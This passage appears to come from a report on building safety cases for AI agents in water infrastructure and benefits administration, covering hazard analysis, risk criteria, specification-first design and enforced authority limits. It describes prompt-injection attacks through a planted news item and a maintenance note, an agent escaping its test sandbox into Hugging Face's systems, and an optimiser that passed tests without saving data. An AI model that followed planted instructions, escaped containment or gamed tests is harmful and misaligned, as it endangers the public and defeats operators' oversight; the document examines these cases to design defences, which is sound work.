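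An entry stays in the table even when a safeguard addresses it. The trips should stop the pumps before an overflow, but STPA is a worst-case method, and in the worst case the trips fail too. Keeping the entry also shows what each safeguard can't do. A trip can stop a pump but can't make one run, so it doesn't protect against low pressure, and an abrupt stop can cause a surge. Bloomfield and Rushby give a similar example from aircraft, where engineers who add a fire-suppression system to an electronics bay must then analyse the hazards of that system failing.

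The analyst lists the unsafe control actions before looking for their causes. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) notes that a control loop can produce an unsafe action even when every part works properly, because of the state of the system and the conditions around it. For example, the pump agent might act unsafely by correctly following a price forecast on the hottest day of the year. According to the same paper, errors of timing and duration are likely to be particularly hard to overcome where an AI system acts faster than the people controlling it. Staff have some time to notice a mistake if an agent issues one command an hour, but would have almost none if it issued one every second.

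STPA is systematic, but it does not produce a single correct list of hazards. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that different analysts would plausibly draw different diagrams from the same sources and find different hazards. They regard this as normal for such methods, which still rely on analysts' judgements but make them open to audit. An assessor should therefore ask to see the diagram and the rejected entries as well as the final list.

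### Harms in public services

A water company can detect hazards by measuring quantities such as pressure and water level, but a government department's hazards may be much harder to detect. For example, a wrongful decision to stop someone's benefits looks the same in the department's records as a correct one, and the person affected may not know how to challenge it.

The four questions still apply to an AI system that decides whether benefit payments continue, because its errors are control actions, each with a context and a loss. The system could stop payments to someone who is entitled to them, or fail to raise them after the claimant reports a disability. It could also approve a claim only after the claimant's rent was due, or end payments before a tribunal has heard the claimant's appeal.

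Unequal treatment is harder to find this way because it may not be visible in any one decision. Suppose the system wrongly stops payments to 1% of 100,000 claimants. The error rate could be 0.5% among 90,000 of them and 5.5% among the other 10,000, perhaps people with irregular earnings. People in the smaller group would be eleven times as likely to lose money they were owed, but a department that looked only at the average would see nothing unusual. The department therefore has to list the difference between groups as a separate hazard.

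The BIG ("balanced, integrated and grounded") argument includes such harms in the safety case. An ethical argument sits at the top, supported by an argument about the whole system, which rests on arguments about the AI models inside it. The ethical argument uses four principles from medical ethics: justice, doing good, avoiding harm and respecting people's autonomy. It has to show that the benefits, the remaining risks and any limits on people's autonomy are fairly distributed among everyone affected. Two of its supporting claims are that no group bears risk without benefiting and that the system does not entrench existing inequalities.

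These claims matter for infrastructure as well. When pressure falls, homes on the highest ground lose their water first, while every customer may share the savings on electricity. In the benefits example, the department saves staff time and the claimants bear most of the risk. If the safety case states who benefits and who bears the risk, an assessor can challenge the trade-off directly, whereas a separate ethics document might never reach the engineers.

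The weak point is the step from principles to requirements, for which Habli and colleagues say few practical methods exist. Their example is a robot that helps people dress at home. It has to monitor a user who may be undressed, so designers must decide how much privacy to give up for safety. The researchers describe a process for turning such conflicts into explicit rules, but people still have to decide what the rules should be. A department can measure the gap between 0.5% and 5.5%, but it can't determine by measurement how large a gap is fair, so it has to state the gap it will accept and defend that choice.

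### Choosing an acceptance criterion

Operators mostly choose among three kinds of risk criterion: an absolute limit, a requirement to be no worse than a comparator, and a requirement to reduce the risk to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

**An absolute limit** sets a level of risk that the system must not exceed. The best-known British limits come from HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). An annual risk of death above 1 in 1,000 is generally unacceptable for workers, as is one above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them in the wider interest of society. HSE bases such limits on the idea that everyone has a right to a certain level of protection, whatever the benefits to others. Actual risks are usually far lower. In construction, for example, the annual risk of death was about 1 in 21,000 at the end of the 1990s.

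An absolute limit is easiest to defend when people can count the harm and a body with public authority has set the limit. It is also easy to manipulate through the choice of unit. A limit of one hazardous command in 10,000 allows about 0.9 a year for an agent that sends one command an hour, but about 53 a year for an agent that sends one every minute. A limit can also be manipulated by applying it to each hazard separately. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018), in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, explain that the limits for an individual cover all the hazards that person faces, so companies must set stricter targets for single events. If a site had ten possible accidents and allowed each to expose the same neighbour to the public limit of 1 in 10,000, the total risk could reach ten times that limit.

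A precise number can also tell readers little. Lee and colleagues illustrate one style of argument with an imagined organisation that accepts a system because its risk score of 0.18 is below the approved threshold of 0.25. Unless the organisation explains what harm people could suffer at a score of 0.25, and how many could suffer it, outsiders cannot judge whether the threshold is strict.

**A comparator** is useful when the AI system takes over work people already do, especially when no one has agreed an absolute limit. A department that uses AI to score tenders might compare the system with its own human evaluators. The comparison is defensible if the department has measured both on the same cases and has reason to think the existing process is acceptable.

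Operators can make the test easier by choosing a poor comparator or by measuring only what the AI does well. If the test allows each new version to be up to 5% worse than the last, five updates can leave a system 28% worse than the original, even though every version passed. Even with a fairly chosen comparator, the failure rate may be uncertain. Two overflows in 20 years under the old timetable give an estimate of one a decade, but are statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from one in about 80 years to one in about three.

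In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) reject average human performance as a criterion for safety-critical AI. They argue that AI systems fail in unpredictably different ways from people, so matching average human performance is not enough to show how much harm a system could do. Their argument is strong for pumps and has some force in government too. A hundred caseworkers will make different mistakes, but a single model may make the same mistake about everyone in similar circumstances. A department that has no better criterion than a comparator should therefore compare the pattern of errors as well as the rate. The public may also expect more of machines than of people. Bloomfield and Rushby report a judgement that deaths caused by autonomous vehicles are 100 times less tolerable than deaths caused by human drivers.

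**ALARP**, with its test of gross disproportion, suits a system whose risks people will tolerate for its benefits, provided that the operator can identify the remaining options for reducing risk and estimate their costs. Comparing costs with benefits sets no upper limit on risk, so HSE combines this test with the absolute limits above.

A company can make a safety measure look too expensive by changing the baseline it is compared against. The second water-level sensor described earlier would cost £60,000 and avert £40,000 of losses, so the company probably has to fit it. Suppose the company first installs a cheap software alarm that averts £25,000 of the same losses. The sensor now averts only a further £15,000 and seems too expensive, at four times that amount. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, written for inspectors, prevents this by requiring companies to judge all the options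 against the same baseline. It also rules out accepting a less protective option because it is much cheaper. The guidance accepts that a measure necessary at a new plant may not be reasonably practicable at an old one. An operator might therefore be tempted to present an AI system as a small change to old equipment, and an assessor should check whether it is one.

The three kinds can be combined. Habli and colleagues describe a satellite system that uses AI to detect wildfires. It has to find 95% of the active fires that its instrument captures, locate them to within 200 metres and alert the emergency services within three hours of a fire starting. The criterion for false alarms is a comparator. The system must raise no more than the existing alert service, which averaged 52 a month. This division is sensible because a missed fire can kill people, while false alarms mainly waste resources,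 as the existing service already does. However, a fire hidden from the instrument does not count against the 95%, so only the three-hour limit would show that the system had missed it.

Who should choose the criterion is partly a political question. Khlaaf and Myers West draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis, who thought that in a democracy the technologist's job ends with measuring the risk. Starr also distinguished ways of adding up harm. A scale that gives priority to individuals counts one person disabled for a year as worse than 365 people disabled for a day each, although the total is the same. A benefits department faces the same choice when it weighs one claimant's lost year of income against a day's delay for hundreds, and technical staff can't settle it by calculation. Industrial companies set their own targets, but within a regulator's limits.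 A department using AI for benefits may have no such limits, which gives it more reason to consult claimants before choosing a criterion.

### Writing the top claim

Lee and colleagues sort claims into three types, which can overlap. An assertion claim is that the system is acceptably safe, or at least as safe as something else. A constraint claim is that the system is safe under stated conditions, and possibly also that it moves to a safe state if those conditions no longer hold. A capability claim is that the system is safe because there is something it can't do.

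Capability claims vary in strength according to what prevents the action. The claim that the agent cannot switch off the trips is strong if the agent has no connection to them, because an engineer can check this by inspecting the wiring. If the agent merely tends to refuse such requests because of its training, the claim is only as strong as the company's attempts to get the agent to comply.

The water company's top claim combines an assertion with constraints:

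> The pump-scheduling agent, using the stated version of its model, is acceptably safe for deciding which pumps fill this reservoir while demand and water level stay within the stated limits, the hard-wired trips are working and trained staff are on duty. "Acceptably safe" means that fewer than one in 10,000 commands reaching the plant could cause low pressure, an overflow or a pressure surge if the trips failed.

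At 8,760 commands a year, the criterion allows about 0.9 hazardous commands a year, but floods would be much rarer. If every hazardous command threatened an overflow, and the trips failed once in 100 times they were needed, there would be an overflow about once in 110 years. The trips don't protect against low pressure, so the company should count the three hazards separately even though one limit covers them all. It also has to show by testing that the agent meets the limit, which will take far more than a few weeks of trouble-free running.

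Meeting the limit would not fully discharge the company's legal duty, so the safety case also needs an ALARP argument. It needs a separate sub-claim about the agent failing to send commands, because the criterion counts only commands that reach the plant. An agent that stopped sending them would meet the criterion even if the reservoir ran dry as a result.

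## Choosing the order of design: capability first or specification first

After writing its top claim, an operator has to decide what to design first. In capability-first design, it chooses a capable model and then adds filters, monitoring and human review. A specification is a written statement, precise enough to check, of what the system must do, may do and must never do. In specification-first design, the operator fixes the specification, the means of verification, the limits of the system's authority and the records it will keep before it chooses or connects a model.

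Capability-first and specification-first design can produce systems that look alike, each with a model, some automatic checks and some staff, but the operator has to prove different things. A capability-first safety case depends mostly on how the model behaves, while a specification-first case depends mostly on whether the rules are right and whether anything can bypass them.

### The two orders, step by step

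A capability-first project usually begins with a demonstration. A team tries a general-purpose model on some of its work, likes the results, connects the model to the organisation's files and writes a prompt (instructions for the model). It tests the system on past cases, and when it finds a fault, it edits the prompt or adds a filter to block that kind of output. It then assigns staff to check the outputs that the filters don't block, releases the system to a few users and fixes faults as people report them.

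These repairs can cause new faults. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, gives an example, with invented figures, of an agent that screens customers' product reviews before publication. Editing the prompt raises the agent's overall score from 91% to 93.5%, but in 3 of 20 test cases the agent now approves reviews that contain personal data. A team that looked only at the overall score would release the new version.

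A specification-first team starts with the rules and decides what evidence would show that the system had followed each one. Next it decides what the system may read and change, and what the system will record. It then builds the enforcement layer, software outside the model that checks each proposed action and blocks those that break the specification. The team tests this layer on bad actions that engineers write by hand. It compares models only after that, and may find that it doesn't need one. Song advises using an agent only if its benefit over an ordinary program or fixed workflow that meets the same specification justifies its cost and complexity.

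Liming Zhu and Qinghua Lu of CSIRO call a related approach verifiability-first engineering. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) explains that in this approach, the need to be able to check a claim constrains the design from the outset. This can change how engineers divide up a problem and what intermediate results they ask the system to produce. Suppose a benefits office wants to know whether a claimant is still entitled to payments. If a model answers only yes or no, a caseworker has to redo the whole assessment to check it. If the model instead extracts the claimant's monthly earnings and cites the payslip page where they appear, the caseworker can check the figure in seconds, and ordinary software can compare it with the earnings limit.

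### One benefits office, two safety cases

In this example, the office receives 50,000 reports a year of changes in claimants' circumstances, such as a new job or address. It wants an AI assistant to read the documents and propose whether each claimant's payments should continue, change or stop. The worst common harm is stopping payments to someone entitled to them. The office's acceptance criterion is one wrongful stop per 1,000 reports, or 50 a year. All the figures and rules are invented.

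The capability-first safety case multiplies three error rates. In a test on past cases, the assistant wrongly proposed to stop payments 2% of the time. A filter picks out 80% of those wrong proposals for a full manual assessment, leaving 20%. Staff check everything else and miss 10% of the wrong proposals that remain. Multiplying 2%, 20% and 10% gives 0.04%, or 20 wrongful stops a year, which is well within the limit.

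The figure for staff is the most questionable, because the office probably measured it on a sample of ordinary mistakes, but the mistakes that reach staff are plausible enough to get past the filter. If staff catch only half of these, the total rises to 100 a year, twice the limit. Staff would also get little practice at finding them, since only about one in 250 of the proposals they check would be wrong. A caseworker who checked 50 a day would see a wrong one about once a week.

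For the specification-first safety case, the office writes its rules before it chooses a model. The assistant may propose stopping a claimant's payments, but they continue until a named official has approved the proposal and the claimant has had 14 days to respond. No payment stops while an appeal is pending. An enforcement layer between the assistant and the payment system blocks any action that breaks these rules. The office argues that no forbidden action can reach the payment system, and that stopping payments under the rules is acceptably safe. This argument relies less on the assistant's test score. The office still needs to measure how often officials approve a wrong proposal and the claimant does not respond, because it cannot show from the rules alone that there are fewer than 50 such cases a year.

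Each argument rests on premises that can fail.

| Order | The argument assumes that | It fails if, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability first | The test cases resemble live cases | Benefit rules change, or claimants send kinds of document that the test did not include |
| Capability first | The filter recognises the errors that matter | The assistant makes a kind of error that nobody saw in testing |
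| Capability first | Staff catch most of what the filter misses | Wrong proposals look plausible, or are too rare to keep staff alert |
| Capability first | The model, the filter and the staff fail independently | One misleading document deceives all three |
| Specification first | The rules are correct and cover every serious harm | A claimant in hospital cannot respond within 14 days, and no rule allows for this |
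| Specification first | The enforcement layer checks every action | A nightly file transfer changes payments without passing through it |
| Specification first | The data that the rules use are true | The appeals database is offline, and the software treats the lack of an answer as "no appeal" |

Song tested a mistake like the one in the last row. The task was to supply 600 kilowatts from two data centres, one with 400 kilowatts to spare and the other with no record. A program written in a common style treated the missing record as zero and reported a shortage of 200 kilowatts. A second program, written to a specification that distinguished "missing" from "zero", reported that it lacked the evidence to answer. When the record really was zero, both programs correctly reported the shortage. The test shows that ordinary code around a model can pass false facts to correct rules, but it did not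 measure how well agents perform, because neither program contained a language model.

Later changes also affect the two safety cases differently. An update to the model could invalidate most of the capability-first premises, but it leaves the office's rules and enforcement layer unchanged. A change in benefits law could undermine both cases. An assessor can look for gaps in the rules by reading them, but compliance tests can't reveal a missing rule. The system could therefore pass every test while people in hospital lose their payments.

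### What a specification contains

Kumar and Jha (2026) argue in *The Missing Layer* that specifications are the neglected part of AI oversight, using an invented case modelled on documented attacks. A financial firm's assistant reads client records, market data and news, and drafts emails for a manager to review. It works well for four months. Then an attacker publishes a news item with a hidden instruction telling AI assistants to recommend that the client wire money to a particular account. The assistant includes the recommendation in its draft. The manager, who is busy and has come to trust the system, sends it with minor edits, and the money is gone before the firm's daily compliance review.

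Kumar and Jha divide oversight into five layers:

- legibility, which lets people see what the agent did and why;
- specification, which turns people's intentions into rules that software can check;
- mediation, which controls what the agent can affect;
- evaluation, which measures whether the system behaves as intended;
- escalation, which brings in a person when something goes wrong.

In the email case, the logs recorded the assistant's reasoning, the assistant could only draft, and the daily review found the problem, though too late. The firm had no rule, however, that news could inform a summary but not lead to a recommended action. Kumar and Jha argue that the other layers depend on such rules, since a monitor needs criteria for what to flag and an evaluation needs a threshold.

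They consider this rule easy to enforce, which seems optimistic, because software would have to interpret language to detect whether a sentence recommends an action. The firm could more easily enforce a narrower rule that no draft may contain bank details that are not in its records. It would have stopped this attack, but not one that advised the client to sell some shares.

Kumar and Jha's sample specifications cover a data warehouse, a travel agent and a system that advises doctors on doses. Together they suggest six parts, which the benefits office might fill in as follows:

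- Conditions that must always hold: no payment stops while an appeal is pending.
- Permissions: the assistant may read claim files and propose changes, but may not alter anyone's bank details.
- Assumed adversary: any document from outside the office may contain text written to steer the assistant, and the rules must hold even if the assistant follows it.
- Owner: the head of benefits decisions answers for the rules.
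- Change process: a new version needs approval from the legal team and the head of payment security.
- Retention period: the office keeps its records, and every version of the rules, until the last date on which a claimant could appeal.

The adversary entry, more than any other, distinguishes a specification from a description of good behaviour. In the data warehouse example, Kumar and Jha treat the agent itself as the adversary and assume it may try to write anything, so the rules have to hold without its cooperation.

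Six principles are meant to distinguish good specifications from poor ones. People who know the work should be able to write the specification without training in formal logic (elicitability). Rules from different teams should combine without contradiction (composability), and a word should mean the same thing in every system (conformity). If "income" means pay before tax in one database and after tax in another, the enforcement layer could apply the office's rule correctly and still stop the wrong payments. Rule writers should assume that someone will try to break the rules (adversary-awareness). Staff should be able to trace every blocked or approved action to a specific version of a rule (traceability), and a named authority should control changes (governability). The last two principles let an investigator find out after an incident whether the software failed to apply a rule or the rule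 itself was wrong.

Song's behaviour contracts, published in November 2026, put similar ideas into a working document. Each contract covers one consequential decision, such as stopping a payment, and has one accountable owner. It states what evidence the agent must have, which outcomes are acceptable, what the agent must never do, and how much time and cost the agent is allowed. It also states when the agent should decline to reach a conclusion, ask the user to clarify, or pass the decision to a person. A contract can accept more than one outcome because two differently worded letters to a claimant may both be right.

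Tests and filters refer to the contract's numbered rules, but the contract never refers to tests or filters, so engineers can replace the model without rewriting the contract. Before the owner approves a draft, the team checks real records to see whether the data can support the rules. If the team finds that the appeals database is always two days out of date, for example, the owner could require a phone call to the tribunal before any payment stops. Song's smallest useful version has one contract, about 8 to 20 test situations, tests of the controls around the model, and production records labelled with the contract's version.

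### Guaranteed-safe AI, the strictest form

*Towards guaranteed safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposed a much more demanding version of specification-first design. Developers would use a formal model of the world to prove mathematically that an AI system would meet a safety specification. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started its Safeguarded AI programme to demonstrate the idea. It also hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

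The programme has since changed direction. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised programme thesis of May 2026, gives two reasons. General-purpose AI had advanced faster than expected, so ARIA moved £18 million from training specialised models into tools for writing and checking proofs. International agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple suggested a formally verified firewall to demonstrate the tools. Such a firewall could protect power grids and water systems, which now use the internet for connections that once ran over dedicated wires. A water company might find this more useful in practice than the original plan, because it could install a verified firewall without waiting for proofs about its AI model.

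### The case for starting from capability

Many of a general-purpose model's strengths and faults become apparent only when people use it, so a team that writes its specification first may write it for the wrong task. People also find out what they want by using a system. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a manager who doesn't realise that large refunds need human approval until an agent has paid out the first four-figure one.

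Some requirements are so obvious that nobody writes them down. Krentsel and colleagues describe an AI optimiser that was given the task of speeding up a data store. Its version ran six times faster and passed every test, but did not save the data. The test data followed a predictable pattern, so the program regenerated each value when the test read it. The requirements did not state that the store must keep whatever its users put in, evidently because the engineers who wrote them took this for granted, as a human engineer building the store would have.

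A capable model may also handle a case that the people who wrote the rules did not foresee. If a claimant's file contains a hospital letter, the assistant might notice it and propose a delay, while the 14-day rule would let the payment stop. This is probably the best reason to keep some judgement even where rules are possible.

Procurement also pushes public bodies towards capability first. The Australian Government's *Statement 2* requires agencies that design an AI system to consider whether to reuse pretrained models and whether to build the system or buy it off the shelf. A public body that buys a finished product cannot rebuild it around its own specification.

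Supporters of specification-first design can accept much of this, because a team can explore a model without giving it any authority. The benefits office could run several models on closed files, with no connection to live payments, and use what it learned to write better rules. Zhu and colleagues say that "first" in their own related approach means priority in design decisions, not a strict order in time. A buyer can also write its specification before it invites tenders, and test every product on the same situations. This reply is weakest when the office has already installed the product, or when only one supplier sells what it needs.

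### Objections to writing the specification first

The most general objection to writing the specification first is that it will be incomplete. Meyer (2025), in *AI for software engineering*, counts specifying goals among the hardest parts of software engineering. Krentsel and colleagues argue that in an open and changing world nobody can certify that written requirements fully capture what people want, partly because nobody can judge every possible situation in advance.

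Even a complete set of rules may be impossible to check. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper that must decide, from the code alone, whether to let a program run. A program might search for a solution to a mathematical puzzle and perform a forbidden action only if it finds one. That program is safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A set of machine-checkable rules that approved every safe program and no unsafe one would therefore have to settle every such puzzle, and Turing's work on the halting problem shows that no procedure can do so. A gatekeeper that watches a program run can catch a forbidden action when it happens, but a clean record does not show that the program will stay safe.

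The theorem matters to an operator whose agent writes and runs its own programs, but much less for the pump-scheduling agent. If the station has two pumps that are either on or off, that agent has only four possible commands each hour, and software can check each of them. Pérez-Acle also shows that a gatekeeper can still work for programs in general if the task has a checkable list that includes everything the gatekeeper must allow and nothing it must refuse, though it may reject some safe programs that nobody needs. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the hard cases were rare. They came mainly from programs built to defeat the gatekeeper, so their rarity offers little reassurance to an operator that expects attackers.

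Kumar and Jha respond more modestly to incompleteness, accepting that specifications will contain errors but arguing that people can trace a failure to a written rule and correct it. Krentsel and colleagues add that people can completely specify tightly bounded properties, such as whether a circuit adds two small numbers correctly. The rule that no payment stops during an appeal is fairly close to this kind of property, but the rule that the office treats claimants fairly is far from it.

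Law raises a related difficulty because benefits rules often depend on phrases such as "good cause", which officials and tribunals interpret case by case. Krentsel and colleagues observe of software requirements that people can often judge a concrete case more easily than they can state the general rule, and the same seems true of much law. The office can still formalise the procedure around the judgement. Before a payment stops, its software can check that a named official has considered whether the claimant had good cause and has recorded a reason. This prevents an automatic decision that no official has considered, but the software cannot assess whether the official's reason is good.

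Using AI to turn legal text into formal rules would introduce errors. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in agents. On one benchmark, language models translated ordinary language into a formal planning language with the correct meaning only 25% to 34% of the time. The translations were often valid code, so software would have accepted them. Newer models may do considerably better, but someone who understands the law would still have to compare the formal rule with the original text.

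A correct rule can also fail because the formal model differs from the world. The enforcement layer for the pumps checks commands against the level gauge's reading, so if the gauge sticks, the layer may check every command perfectly and still cause an overflow. A mathematical proof about the enforcement layer would also depend on the gauge being accurate. Krentsel and colleagues recommend writing such assumptions down and monitoring them during operation, though this covers only the assumptions that somebody thought to list. The company could compare the gauge with a second sensor and return to the fixed timetable when they disagree.

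Specification-first design also used to seem too expensive for anything but aircraft and similar systems. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) argues that AI has reversed this, and that machine-checked proof now makes development at AI speed more productive. But a system can be proved to follow its rules even if the rules are wrong. Ammann notes that as AI takes over proving, trust increasingly depends on the specifications and assumptions, so people must audit these carefully. A benefits office that can afford a proof of its enforcement layer may still have only two officials who know the appeal rules well enough to review them.

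### How much has anyone measured?

Kumar and Jha are building CARMA, a prototype for agents that load data into warehouses. It is meant to use one specification to block bad actions, evaluate the agent and alert people. They have implemented three of their six principles and partly completed the others, but report no measured results. Song likewise offers no controlled comparison with a named model. These works give operators good reasons to try the approach, but they cannot show how many harmful actions it would prevent.

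Measured results for separate parts of the approach are mixed. *VReAct* (2026) reports a small pilot, limited to short tasks of one kind, in which ordinary, rule-based checks produced eight of the nine corrections to an agent's work at no extra running cost. Monitoring during operation reduced unsafe actions by 65% in a study of household agents that Dantas and colleagues reviewed.

Another study in the review shows why blocking bad actions is not enough. Safeguards blocked 94% of unsafe actions by agents carrying out transactions, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Similarly, an assistant that is prevented from stopping a payment might reduce it to a penny. The office could add a rule against that, but it should also measure how many claims the assistant handles both safely and correctly,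 since a claimant suffers whether a safeguard blocks a payment or the assistant stops it. Dantas and colleagues gave seven of the nine main claims in their review the lowest rating for certainty, and expect further studies to produce substantially different figures.

Supporters of specification-first design have better evidence from conventional software. Ammann cites an American military research programme in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. This supports using verified software for the enforcement layer, which is conventional code, but it does not support any claim about the model behind it. The evidence for capability-first design is not clearly stronger. There are plenty of test scores, but they measure the model, and the benefits office's calculation depended just as much on how well tired staff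 catch plausible mistakes.

### Matching the order to the deployment

Specification-first design suits systems that have few possible actions and could do serious harm, if people can write down what counts as harm. The pump-scheduling agent meets these conditions, since the company can set limits on water level, pressure and pump starts before it looks at any model. Releasing payments and opening electrical switches are similar. An agent that writes its own programs is a harder case, and its operator would do better to restrict it to a short list of approved operations than to judge whatever code it produces.

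Capability-first design is reasonable when the system has little authority and people can easily spot and reverse its mistakes. If an assistant suggests wording for a letter that a caseworker rewrites and signs, a long specification would take more work than it saved. The office should still reconsider this choice when the task changes. The assistant in Kumar and Jha's email case could only write drafts, but once the manager had stopped reading them closely, it had much more influence than one would expect from its permissions.

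Much work in public services needs a mixture of the two orders, because some of its rules are exact and others call for judgement. The benefits office could first try several models on closed files, then write its specification and build the enforcement layer. It could then test how well each model judges the cases that the rules leave open, choose the best one, and finally connect it to live claims. Its safety case would rely on enforced rules for appeals and approvals, and on test results and measurements of how well officials catch mistakes for whether a proposal was right.

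Sometimes the product determines which order is possible. If a supplier's system writes directly to the payment database and the office cannot place a check between them, the office can only make a capability-first argument, whatever it would have preferred. It should then limit the product to work whose errors its staff can find and undo, or buy a different product.

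## Setting the limits of the system's authority

Whichever order of design an operator follows, its safety case has to state both what the system can do and what the operator has told it to do. As with the hard-wired trips, the water company gets much more assurance from an agent that cannot reach the station's chlorine dosing equipment than from one that has been told to leave it alone. The company therefore needs an authority boundary, an enforced limit on what a system can read, change or start.

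The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which cyber security agencies from five countries co-wrote, describes a hypothetical agent that installs security patches and can write to every part of the file system because its owner has allowed it to. Somebody outside the IT team asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. An assessor who knew only the agent's task would have looked for hazards in patching and had no reason to consider the deletion of logs.

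An agent can also exceed its intended limits without anyone misusing it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well an agent could exploit software flaws and relied on the test environment to contain it, but the agent escaped through an unknown vulnerability. It broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and took roughly 17,600 actions over several days. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) points out that, on the available evidence, the agent was still pursuing the goal OpenAI had given it.

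DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, also explains why limits matter more for an AI system than for an employee. Engineers know they may lose their jobs if they override a safety limit, and this affects how they act. Engineers can retrain an AI system or switch it off after an accident, but the system has no career to protect when it acts. The company is still liable, so it has a reason to prevent harm, but it has to put controls in place before the system acts. DeBardeleben concludes that the process that proposes an action should not be the only one that approves it, and that the case for trusting a system must get stronger as its actions become more consequential and harder to undo.

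### What an authority statement contains

In FedScoop's *Federal AI needs an authority ladder before agents get the keys*, a commentary from September 2026, the consultant Gleb Tsipursky proposes that every AI agent a US agency buys should come with an authority statement. It would cover six items, which the water company might fill in as follows:

| Item | Entry for the pump agent |
|---|---|
| Credentials | One, valid for an hour, for submitting pump commands at this station |
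| Network reach | The enforcement layer and the supplier's model service, with no route to the pump controllers or the dosing equipment |
| Data access | Read-only copies of water levels, flows, pump status, electricity prices and maintenance notes |
| Code execution | None |
| Outside communication | Only what the agent sends to the supplier's model service |
| Actions without approval | Switching the station's two pumps on or off within the specified limits |

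The company should check these entries on the live network, because design documents may be wrong or out of date. For example, an engineer can log in with the agent's credential, try to reach the dosing equipment and confirm that the attempt fails. The entry for outside communication is easy to get wrong, because if the supplier hosts the model, every reading the agent processes leaves the company, even though the agent can't send an email.

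It would also help to name who can withdraw the system's authority. Arthur Sidney, a lawyer and former congressional chief of staff, argues in Nextgov's *The government is buying AI faster than it is assigning authority* that someone in each agency should be able to halt or restrict a system without first going through legal, procurement and technical reviews. At the pumping station, that person should be the duty controller, because a reservoir could overflow while staff tried to reach a manager.

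Tsipursky's proposal also includes a ladder with three levels of authority, each with its own controls.

| Level | What the system can do | Controls due |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Read approved information, analyse it and propose outputs for a person to act on | Ordinary controls on data, privacy and accuracy, and human review |
| Bounded | Take reversible actions in a tightly limited environment | Short-lived credentials, minimal access, full logs, and approval before the agent crosses into higher-impact systems |
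| Consequential | Run code on live systems, enter sensitive networks, send outsiders messages that nobody has checked, change records that matter, or take decisions with legal, financial, security or operational effects | Independent evaluation of capability and security, strong isolation, continuous monitoring, rapid withdrawal of credentials, and tested incident procedures |

Contracting officers and chief information officers would have to approve any increase in authority. The ladder is one consultant's proposal, and Tsipursky offers no evidence that it reduces incidents. Its practical advantage is that it bases controls on what the system can access, which an agency can inspect, rather than on the model's capability, which may change with every update.

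The pump agent doesn't fit neatly on one level. Staff can stop a pump that the agent has started, but they can't undo a flood. The agent counts as bounded rather than consequential only because the enforcement layer keeps the water within limits. The company can reasonably apply the controls for bounded agents to the model if it evaluates the enforcement layer as strictly as it would a consequential system.

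### From a proposed command to a running pump

The specification sets four rules for the agent:

- The reservoir stays between 40% and 90% full.
- The station makes at most two pump starts an hour.
- The agent has no access to chemical dosing.
- Any pump command that would break the limits on level or starts needs the duty controller's approval.

With two pumps and one command an hour, the agent can't cause more than two starts an hour while it works normally. The limit on starts is still needed because a software fault could make the agent resend commands every few minutes, or staff might already have started a pump by hand. The enforcement layer therefore has to count every start at the station, whoever ordered it.

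The model can only propose a command. The enforcement layer then makes three checks in order:

1. Permission: is the credential valid, and does it cover this kind of command for this equipment?
2. Policy: does the command obey the rules that don't depend on the water level, such as the limit on starts?
3. Plant state: given the current level, the pumps' output and the expected demand, will the level stay within its limits for the next hour?

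The layer then allows the command, blocks it or sends it to a person.

Suppose each pump raises the level by 8 percentage points an hour, and customers' demand at night lowers it by 4. One night, the agent starts both pumps at 2 am and keeps them running at 3 am. The layer's decisions that night include these:

| Time and level | Proposed command | Permission | Policy | Plant state | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
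| 2 am, 62% | Start both pumps | Valid | Two starts, within the limit | 74% by 3 am | Allowed |
| 3.10 am, 76% | Raise the chlorine dose | Not covered | Not checked | Not checked | Blocked |
| 4 am, 86% | Keep both pumps running | Valid | No new starts | 98% by 5 am | Sent to the duty controller |

The agent tried to raise the chlorine dose because an outsider had planted an instruction in a maintenance note. The layer could block the change without recognising the instruction as malicious, because dosing is outside the agent's authority whatever the reason for the request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, describes a similar attack on an office assistant. A user asks for a summary of the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a request to send the user's salary details to an outside address.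 The enforcement layer refuses because the user authorised the assistant only to read the calendar, not to look up salaries or send email.

The 4 am command shows that blocking a command is not always safe. Each command sets which pumps run until the next one, so if the layer discarded this command, both pumps would keep running and the level would reach 90% in 20 minutes. The layer has to put the plant into a safe state before it requests a decision from the controller. Here it stops both pumps gradually, to avoid a pressure surge, and the level falls to 82% by 5 am even if the controller never replies. Near the lower limit, the safe state would have the pumps running, so the company has to specify a default for each limit.

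Surapani and colleagues find a trade-off in where to place the enforcement layer. A check close to the model can use the task and the documents behind a request, but a command sent by another route may bypass it. A check close to the equipment is harder to bypass but may confirm only that the credential is valid. For the pumps, the final check belongs close to the equipment, because a command that would overflow the reservoir is dangerous whatever its reason. A benefits office may need both kinds of check. Whether its assistant should send a claimant's file to another department depends on who asked and why.

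### Credentials that expire and authority that shrinks

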